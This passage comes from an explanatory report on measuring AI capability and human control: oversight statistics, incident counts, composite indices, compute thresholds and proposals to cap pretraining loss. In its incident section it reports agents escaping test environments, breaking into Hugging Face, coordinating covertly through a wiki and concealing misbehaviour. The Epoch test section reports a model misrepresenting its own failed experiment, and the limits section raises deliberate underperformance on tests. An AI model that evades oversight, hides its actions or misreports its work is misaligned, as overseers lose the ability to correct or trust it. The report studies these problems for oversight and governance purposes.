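The cut-off rose smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already work more independently than people let them. Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model, or an agent that divides its work among several others, finishes the same work in a shorter turn. Turn length is also not comparable with METR's time horizon, which is based on how long a person would need for a task.

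How people supervise Claude Code also changes with experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude acts without manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

New users tend to approve each action in advance, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users more often let Claude work and step in when something needs correcting. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent rather than a loss of oversight. The higher interruption rate among experienced users supports that view, but people who distrust agents may have stopped using the product before they became experienced. Following the same users over time would show how much each one changed.

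Interruptions are also an imperfect count of the mistakes people catch. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to carry on alone.

### Fewer interruptions

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. That could mean that Claude made fewer mistakes or that people noticed fewer of them. Suppose, for simplicity, that every intervention corrects one mistake:

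| | August | December, if Claude improved | December, if people paid less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per session | 6 | 3.7 | 6 |
| Share noticed | 90% | 90% | 55% |
| Interventions | 5.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Mistakes missed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.7 |

The indicator is the same in both versions of December, but people miss about seven times as many mistakes in the second.

Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled over the same period, which is fairly good evidence that some of the extra trust was justified. But the staff may also have become less attentive, since people may watch a good agent less closely than they should. Distinguishing justified trust from inattention would require searching finished sessions for missed mistakes, similar to Chan and colleagues' retrospective checks.

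People also supervised harder work less closely. Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from other companies' use of its models. People had some involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, but mistakes are probably also hardest to notice afterwards in complex tasks.

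Of all the calls in the sample, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. The 73% average does not show how many of those actions a person had approved. Claude classified each call individually, without seeing the customers' whole systems. Some customers may review the work later, so the figures may understate human involvement.

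### Counting incidents

Chan and colleagues also want companies to count real cases in which AI tried to subvert their research, for example by sabotaging an experiment. The incident lists that companies publish often cover a wider range of misbehaviour. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

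The 19 cases were published without the number of tasks OpenAI's agents carried out in that time, so they don't give a rate. If the agents had carried out a million tasks, the rate would be one published case in about 53,000 tasks, and with a billion tasks, it would be one in 53 million. The total would still need to exclude the many tasks that give an agent no opportunity to do that kind of harm, like most of the transcripts that Anthropic searched for break-ins.

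The numerator is uncertain as well:

$$\text{published cases} = \text{real cases} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{share disclosed}$$

Suppose a company's agents misbehave 200 times in one year, and the company detects 10% of the cases and publishes all 20. The next year it improves both its models and its monitoring. Its agents misbehave 100 times, and it detects 60% of the cases and publishes all 60. The published count has tripled, although the number of actual cases has halved.

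Incidents can also be disclosed late. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before it became public. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would place this one in September, although the agents were editing the wiki in May.

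If models learn to conceal misbehaviour, the share detected could fall even as the problem gets worse. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their tools for observing agents as critical security infrastructure. A falling count of detected incidents is therefore poor evidence of better control unless the company can show that its detection has not become less effective.

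Counts also depend on what qualifies as one incident. In early September, Moody counted three major incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, one of them at the UK's AI Security Institute. In another case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That could count as one incident or as one per agent. Some apparent subversion may also result from agents misreading unclear instructions.

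How people discovered each incident may be more informative than the total number of incidents. An incident is some evidence of control if the company's own monitor caught the agent within minutes and staff stopped it, but evidence against control if an outsider reported it months later. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record how they detected each incident, along with its severity and probable cause.

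### What the public can find out

A company may control its AI even if the public has little control over the company. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI replaces most researchers, a handful of people could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities with few internal or external checks. Outsiders can't judge that risk without information that companies mostly keep to themselves.

METR's president argued in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems doing. METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of advanced AI, meaning that people could no longer reliably correct or stop it. In July 2026, it separately set out how independent researchers could investigate incidents, including which questions to answer,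 what access they might need and how to share their findings.

Evaluators' terms of access affect how much readers can learn. METR published its redacted November assessment of Anthropic with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the table, readers could not have distinguished between conclusions that had little evidence and conclusions whose evidence Anthropic had redacted. Jurkovic and colleagues had less access for METR's October review of misalignment risk than Anthropic has since promised independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

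Better access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make structured claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. For example, an auditor with access to the logs could check the claim that a monitor sees every action, but two competent auditors could examine the same evidence and disagree about whether "the risk is low".

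Some of the most useful figures are also the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect data on incidents and on AI's role in high-stakes decisions, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect each company's secrets, but if the number of incidents rose, a government could not tell whether agents had behaved worse or one company had started looking for them more thoroughly.

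## What composite scores hide

A composite indicator is one number calculated from several others. The ECI and the Artificial Analysis index, for example, combine the results of capability tests. Someone who wants a single answer may prefer to merge the separate indicators for capability, alignment and human control as well. Very different systems can get the same composite score, and how the publisher constructs the score determines which differences it hides.

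### Selecting, scaling, weighting and combining

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a guide to building scores that rank countries on things like innovation or sustainable development. It divides the work into ten steps. Four kinds of decision affect the resulting score most.

The first choice a composite score hides is what to include. GDPval covers the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider this a mistake because AI's effects are spread so unevenly across the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Each selection suits a different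 question, but readers can't tell which one from the final score alone.

Next, the publisher has to put hours, percentages and ratings on a common scale. A common method, min-max scaling, sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 100:

$$\text{scaled value} = 100 \times \frac{x - \text{min}}{\text{max} - \text{min}}$$

Suppose models' time horizons range from 1 to 100 hours, and a publisher rescales them to scores from 0 to 100. A model with a 10-hour horizon scores 9 if the publisher rescales the hours themselves, and 50 if it rescales their logarithms. The score also depends on which other models are included. Adding a model with a 1,000-hour horizon would lower the 10-hour model's score under either method.

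The weights in an average determine how much of a gain in one indicator makes up for a loss in another, though they are often described as measures of importance. If capability has a weight of 0.8 and control has 0.2, one extra point of capability makes up for the loss of four points of control. Equal weights are also a choice. The OECD describes methods for setting weights, from statistical formulas to expert panels and public opinion, and compares how the same countries rank under several of them.

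Finally, the publisher has to combine the scaled values. An arithmetic mean adds n values and divides by n, while a geometric mean multiplies them and takes the nth root. The handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is 2.14. Under a geometric mean, a country gains most from raising its lowest score.

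### Capability and control in one score

Suppose someone scores AI systems from 0 to 100 on capability and on how well people can control them:

| System | Capability | Control | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 100 | 25 | 62.5 | 50 | 25 |

Suppose system A scores 80 for capability and 20 for controllability, while system B scores 50 for both. Both have an arithmetic mean of 50, although A is much more capable and much harder to control. The geometric mean does distinguish them, because it is √(80 × 20) = 40 for A and √(50 × 50) = 50 for B.

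The tie between A and B depends on equal weights. If w is the weight on capability, A's weighted average is

$$80w + 20(1 - w) = 20 + 60w$$

while B's is always 50. At w = 0.7, A wins by 62 to 50. At w = 0.3, it loses by 38 to 50. With a weighted geometric mean, A's score is 20 × 4^w, which exceeds 50 only if the weight on capability is above about 0.66. A publisher could therefore put either system first without changing a single measurement.

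Averaging can also hide trends. If a developer's capability and control scores go from 50/50 to 60/40 and then to 80/20 over two years, their arithmetic mean stays at 50, even though capability has risen by 30 points and control has fallen by 30.

A geometric mean reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Doubling one component still cancels out halving the other, so System C, with twice B's capability and half its control, ties with B at 50. Only a rule such as taking the lower of the two scores prevents any compensation, but it ignores improvements in everything except the weakest component.

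Geometric means also need a true zero, which the ECI lacks. If Epoch had chosen lower anchor values, the same gain in capability would have a larger effect on a geometric mean that included the ECI, which could change how the mean ranks systems.

A more basic objection to averaging capability with control is that the two aren't separate benefits. A more capable system usually needs more control, because its mistakes and misbehaviour can do more damage. If capability rises from 50 to 80 while control stays at 50, the change might therefore be worse for safety, yet every mean with a positive weight on capability goes up. Chan and colleagues' oversight gap handles this better, because it widens when systems need more oversight and don't get it.

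### More than one kind of capability

Merging scores is easier to justify when they all measure capability, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) looked for what a single number misses, using principal component analysis. This method finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation in a set of scores, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what is left. The first pattern was general capability. The second separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics for their overall level from models with the opposite profile. Claude models showed this pattern most strongly, so Epoch called it "Claudiness".

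Overall and domain-specific rankings still differed in 2026. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version of the index limited to software engineering, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A software company that chose between them using the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

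The limits of a single score are clearer when it is used to compare people with models. Most people solve nearly all of ARC-AGI's visual puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Many models do the reverse, so no single ranking can fit both results.

In 2026, researchers therefore extended the ECI to four kinds of ability and added nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Their formula gives each benchmark b four weights, which determine how much each ability counts:

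$$\text{score} = g_b + (1 - g_b)\,\sigma(a_{b1}\theta_1 + a_{b2}\theta_2 + a_{b3}\theta_3 + a_{b4}\theta_4 - d_b)$$

The θs are the test-taker's abilities, the a's are the benchmark's weights, d is its difficulty, and g is the score that guessing would earn. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

| Ability | Typical tests | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
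|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Visual and abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, advanced mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, long coding tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, largely saturated tests | Unknown, since nobody ran the newest models on them |

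The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the one-axis version did, which is good evidence that one number loses information. The evidence for these four abilities in particular is weaker. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the fit settled on one set of axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average people in fluid intelligence.

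The labels can also mislead. On GPQA's hardest subset, the best model scored 94.6%, compared with 81.2% for experts in the relevant field. But the researchers say that results on the science axis reflect how widely a model can recall facts more than its ability to do science.

Their formula adds the weighted abilities, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one within each benchmark, as in an arithmetic mean. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all of its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. It is therefore still unclear whether strengths make up for weaknesses in real tasks.

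### Epoch's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks like those its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee, and a model's score was the share of those items its work satisfied. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with an average of 65%.

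Both developers then released new models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, a record at the time (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. On Epoch's own work, however, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

Other composites rank the two models differently again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reports the gap on the Artificial Analysis index, and Kan and colleagues the result on GDPx:

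| Composite | Result |
|---|---|
| ECI | Roughly tied |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Fable 5.2 ahead by 3 points |
| Epoch's own work | Fable 5.2 ahead by 17 points |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra ahead |

All four results can be accurate because each covers different work. Kan and colleagues add that GPT-6.2 Astra is bad at software engineering despite its overall lead, so their total also hides a weakness.

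The 17-point gap is moderate evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at the kind of research and analysis Epoch does. There were 11 tasks, so a complete failure on one lowers the average by 9 points, and two such failures could account for the whole gap. Epoch also graded the work by hand against its own standards, which another employer might not share.

The rubric score is itself a composite, and Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employer would reject a report with the wrong conclusion, but a model can still earn most of the rubric's points for such a report if it is clear and has tidy charts, because averaging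 lets the easy items make up for the error.

In November, no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, including the two models with the highest ECI scores. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

### The ten abilities in "A Definition of AGI"

A different approach is to start from a list of abilities rather than from whatever benchmarks exist. In *A Definition of AGI*, from 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence, and gave each one 10 points:

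| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The profile contains much more information than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, so it could not keep learning from experience as an employee does. It gained seven points over GPT-4 in reasoning but none in retrieval or speed.

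Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. One objection is that hearing counts as much as reasoning, although many computer jobs need little hearing. Another is that the weights depend on how psychologists happened to divide human abilities. If storing and retrieving memories counted as one ability instead of two, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61%.

A more serious objection is that the points should not be added at all. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with 90% overall and zero for long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Adding GPT-5's ten results puts it 57% of the way to AGI. A geometric mean of the same results would put it at 0% because it scored zero for long-term memory. That result seems too harsh for a model that was already useful. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' article mentions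 a compromise that penalises uneven profiles less severely and gives GPT-5 roughly 24%.

Newer models would probably score higher, but ability is still uneven. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means about as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still finds that it falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, and he says these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

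### The case for one number

One advantage of composite scores is that people use them. A minister or a journalist will not study 41 benchmarks, but can follow one line on a chart. Without a composite, readers who see 41 results will still form an overall impression, using weights that they never state and that may change from week to week. A published formula at least lets critics examine the weights and recalculate the score with different ones.

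A composite is also less noisy than a single test. If each test has a typical error of 6 points, and the errors are independent, the average of 16 tests has a typical error of 6/√16, or 1.5 points. A real improvement of 4 points would be hard to see on any one test but fairly clear in the average. The benefit is smaller when errors have a common cause, such as a flaw in the software that runs all the tests. With a correlation of 0.25 between the errors, the average would have a typical error of about 3.3 points. A composite can keep measuring progress after one of its tests saturates.

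Separate indicators make it easy to report only the favourable ones. Suppose nothing has changed, and each of ten independent indicators is equally likely to rise or fall by chance. At least one will rise 99.9% of the time, so a company that wants to announce progress will nearly always have a rising indicator to cite. A composite with a formula fixed in advance protects against this because it produces a single result, but the protection is lost if the publisher can change the weights after seeing the results.

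These arguments are strongest when the components move together, because the choice of weights then makes little difference. Ho and colleagues found that one number per model accounts for most of the differences in benchmark scores, so a capability index summarizes the broad trend reasonably well, though it is a poor guide to which of two models with similar scores suits a particular job. Nobody has shown that capability, alignment and control move together. A composite of all three would hide the most when capability rises and control does not, which is the case people most want to know about.

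### Separate indicators and report cards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives no overall score. It has separate charts for fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, safeguards and loss of control, and some show progress on safety while others show growing risk. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get around the safeguards of the later of two models released six months apart. Over roughly two years, success on tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers rose from 5% to 60%. An average could have shown no change, because better safeguards would have offset a greater ability to escape control. With separate charts, a government can see that it may need to respond to that ability even if safeguards continue to improve.

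Separate charts can also mislead. AISI mostly plots the best result so far in each field, which can never fall. The best result in cybersecurity may come from a different model than the best in biology, so the charts together may show a combination of abilities that no single model has. AISI does not intend them for comparing particular models or developers.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies in six areas. These include risk assessment, current harms, governance and plans for existential safety (preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction). The institute publishes a grade for each area as well as an overall grade. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+, but no company got more than a D for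 existential safety.

The overall grade is an average, so, as with the score for capability and control, a good result in one area can hide a bad one in another. A good grade for publishing information can compensate for having no credible plan to control the systems a company is trying to build. On the usual American scale, an A− is worth 3.7 and a D is worth 1.0, so a company with one of each averages 2.35, about the same as a company with a C+ in both areas. The calculation also assumes that the step from D to C represents as much safety as the step from B to A, although letter grades only establish an order. The institute could prevent good grades from hiding a bad one by capping the overall grade at, say, one letter above the lowest grade for any area, which would have held both leading companies to a C at most.

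## Using indicators to set limits

A law may require developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, or developers may agree not to train a model whose pretraining loss falls below some value. An error that hardly matters in a long trend can then determine whether a rule applies. Even Epoch AI's most precise compute estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3, so a model estimated at 10²⁶ FLOP could easily be above or below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

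Rule-makers have to define an indicator before using it to set a limit. If a rule doesn't specify whether compute used to generate synthetic training text counts, two honest developers could report different compute totals for identical models. The indicator also has to be hard to manipulate, and someone other than the developer has to be able to check it.

A single limit works on an ordinal scale, because whether a model is above or below it depends only on the order of scores. Equal steps between scores matter when measuring a trend or when rule-makers decide how far to move the limit.

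### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them to control the economy. The broader version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a forum thread, gives an example from machine learning in which researchers train a model to write summaries that score highly with a second model, itself trained to imitate human ratings. The summaries improve at first. With too much training, the second model's scores stay high but people rate the summaries poorly, because they have become near gibberish.

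People can respond to a target by manipulating the number or by moving effort away from work the number doesn't measure. Suppose a government fines hospitals that keep emergency patients waiting for more than four hours. A hospital could manipulate its waiting times by leaving patients in ambulances outside so that their recorded wait starts later. It could also move nurses from the cancer ward to the emergency department. The shorter waits would be genuine, but cancer patients would get worse care.

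An inspector can catch the hospital with the ambulances. The hospital that moved its nurses has reported honestly and broken no rule, so only a broader rule would help. Similarly, a developer might hide part of a training run to stay under a compute limit, or obey the limit and spend more on better algorithms.

### Legal thresholds for training compute

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Neither law forbids training a model above its compute threshold.

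| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a report when releasing the model, report critical safety incidents |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |
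| Who can change the line | The Commission | The state legislature |

Under the EU law, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In California, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

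Compute has practical advantages as the measure for a legal limit. A developer can work out the total before training begins from the number of chips and the planned duration, and an inspector can check it against records of chips and electricity. A high threshold also spares small companies, because reaching it is expensive. Using 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of peak speed, or roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

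The choice also reflects a theory of how AI improves. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments had largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced capabilities, and he thought this path might be ending. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, but his concern about the assumption still applies because so much progress now comes from reinforcement learning and better methods.

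### How better methods weaken a fixed line

Suppose a legislature chooses 10²⁶ FLOP because models above that line can do something dangerous. If methods become g times as efficient each year, the compute needed for the same ability after t years is

$$C_t = \frac{10^{26}}{g^{\,t}}$$

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
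| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

If the compute needed to train a model with the dangerous ability falls 6-fold a year, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, it would drop below even the EU's line after about 15 months. The legislature could lower its line every year, but it would need to agree on g, and published estimates range from 1.1 to 300. A falling line would also soon apply to people it was never meant for. After four years at 6-fold, it would be about 8 × 10²² FLOP, and a training run of that size would cost around $100,000 at the same chip prices.

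If most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as McCandlish said, then California's SB 53 already excludes some models that advanced the frontier from its definition of "frontier models". Anthropic would still have duties as a developer if it had trained even one model above that threshold. Compute is still a useful first filter for deciding which models to examine, particularly when a regulator can add models that the filter misses, as the Commission can.

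### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Better data and algorithms lower pretraining loss just as more compute does, so a limit on loss would not become outdated in the way a compute limit would. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that this is why Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, considered loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone.

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Under his proposal, Pachocki would have an industry standard specify a first limit and what developers must achieve before exceeding it. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

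He argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from better compression, so people can use loss to anticipate them before knowing what to test for. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He also expects today's methods of checking alignment to become less reliable, and models to get better at recognising tests.

OpenAI's models could reach that range soon. If loss keeps falling at its 2026 pace of about 0.156 a year, released models will go from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months. At the average pace since GPT-4o, about 0.057 a year, that would take about 13 months. OpenAI's latest internal model, at 0.732, is already almost halfway there.

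Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in a broader proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

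Altman and Brockman argue that rules have to be shared, or cautious developers will fall behind. They say OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and that this put the company at a real disadvantage to competitors. But Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. It is also unclear how to translate a limit "relative to people" into a loss, since no loss value corresponds to human ability.

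A few days before Pachocki's article, Leicht (2026) had described the general problem in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*: many people in Washington and San Francisco liked the idea of "pacing" AI (choosing how fast it is developed), but nobody had defined how to do it. He warned that policymakers might rush to adopt a flawed version if nobody did.

### The same cap for different tokenizers

A common limit also needs a common unit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models compress a file equally well, but one tokenizer divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first model's loss is 0.761, the second's is

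$$0.761 \times \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}300} = 0.585$$

A cap at 0.70 per token would allow the first model and forbid the second. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was easy. The adjustment probably is easy, because developers could measure loss per character on the same private text. But whichever company had trained on the material most similar to that text would have an advantage, so choosing the text would be harder than converting the units.

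### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic has the same broad aim. Kaplan writes that developers must not let AI build better AI (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. He welcomes shared measures for pacing but sees several problems with basing a limit on loss.

One problem with a cap on loss is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so the cap could block the wrong model. A cap at 0.89 would have prevented OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed it to train the more capable o3. Faisal reports that Kaplan concludes a given loss indicates roughly the least a model can do but sets no upper bound on its capabilities.

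A cap would also change what developers work on. They could pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe. That could lead to more reward hacking. Every company could then report its loss honestly and still end up with models that are harder to trust. Lorica highlights another of Kaplan's concerns, that developers could use the time under a cap to find better ways to train.

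Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers could easily manipulate loss. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

The objection about reinforcement learning is strong against a cap on loss alone but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which also includes "other measurements" that he has not specified.

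### What Kaplan proposes instead

Critics had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss but had named no concrete alternative. Kaplan now suggests a combination of three measures:

- a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research

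Together, these indicators cover much more than loss does, but each is harder to turn into a fixed limit. Because ECI scores change whenever Epoch refits the index, a limit would have to specify one edition and a fixed set of tests, which would eventually saturate. Estimates of research acceleration are too imprecise to show reliably whether a company has passed a twofold limit.

Developers now want high scores on capability tests, so testers look for leaked questions and training aimed at the test. Under a cap, developers would want low scores on the tests and high performance everywhere else. Keeping the questions private would help much less than it does now, because a developer could train its model to do badly on anything that looked like a test. The model might also deliberately underperform without being trained to.

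Developers already use narrower capability limits in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how companies specify dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to create and use biological weapons. To test for this, researchers can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 10% succeed without it and 30% with it, the model has tripled their success rate. This measure is much closer to the harm people want to prevent than a general score, but it can only detect dangers that somebody has already thought of.

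Faisal also describes a related proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Days are easy to count, and the delay would give people time to examine the model before it helped to build the next one. But someone would have to decide which models advance the frontier and check that nobody inside the company was using them. In late November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

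### A model that never writes the letter Z

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which developers agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. It shows that a developer might comply while sacrificing very little ability. For example, a model that gave zero probability to every token containing the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

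A less extreme version would be harder to notice. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the developer trains the model to give each of those tokens a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Each one adds about 115 to the sum of errors, so the average loss rises by about 0.115. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then have a measured loss of about 0.80, and would appear to comply with a cap that forbids losses below 0.75.

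Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch this trick. Auditors could read the training code and data, or briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. The researchers worry more about cases where it is unclear whether anyone has cheated. A company might have legitimate technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words. The model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction could then be a poor guide to its strength.

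### Progress that builds up behind a cap

Larsen and colleagues think a larger problem is that a cap on trained models does not stop research into better training methods. Unused improvements accumulate, which they call an overhang. If methods improve 6-fold during a one-year cap, a company that starts a training run the day the cap ends could get the same result as a run with six times the compute a year earlier. The company might quickly return close to the old trend. Someone could also steal or leak the methods and use them in a country or company that never accepted the cap.

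Other ways of slowing AI create overhangs too. If companies move computing power from capability research to other uses, they can move it back. If they delay using a new model, its abilities are still there when the delay ends. A loss cap may create a somewhat smaller overhang than a cap on general capability because it allows post-training to continue. But Larsen and colleagues think post-training existing base models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still stronger systems despite the cap.

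They favour the proposal anyway. A delay gives people more time to improve safety, and an overhang makes things worse overall only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They think developers might lift the limits gradually or never, that people would probably notice serious cheating and amend the standard, and that a first agreement could lead to limits on post-training. They would support the proposal more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining algorithms.

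Larsen and colleagues are less worried by two problems that Pachocki himself had listed: loss has no clear connection to tests that people can act on, and nobody knows how low it can go. They see these as problems about when to slow down, and they think the time is now. That will not persuade someone who wants evidence of a particular danger before accepting a limit. They also make a political prediction that an imperfect first agreement would lead to better ones, but companies might instead use a weak cap to argue against stronger rules.

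Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is less favourable. He thinks limits must cover AI research as a whole and prefers caps on compute, with delays in deployment as his second choice. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which would be a problem for any limit that ends when developers reach a safety milestone.

### Four possible bases for a limit

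| Basis | When a developer knows it | Who can check it | How a developer could game it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Inspectors with chip and power records | Leave out part of a run, or record it as another project | Better methods and distillation |
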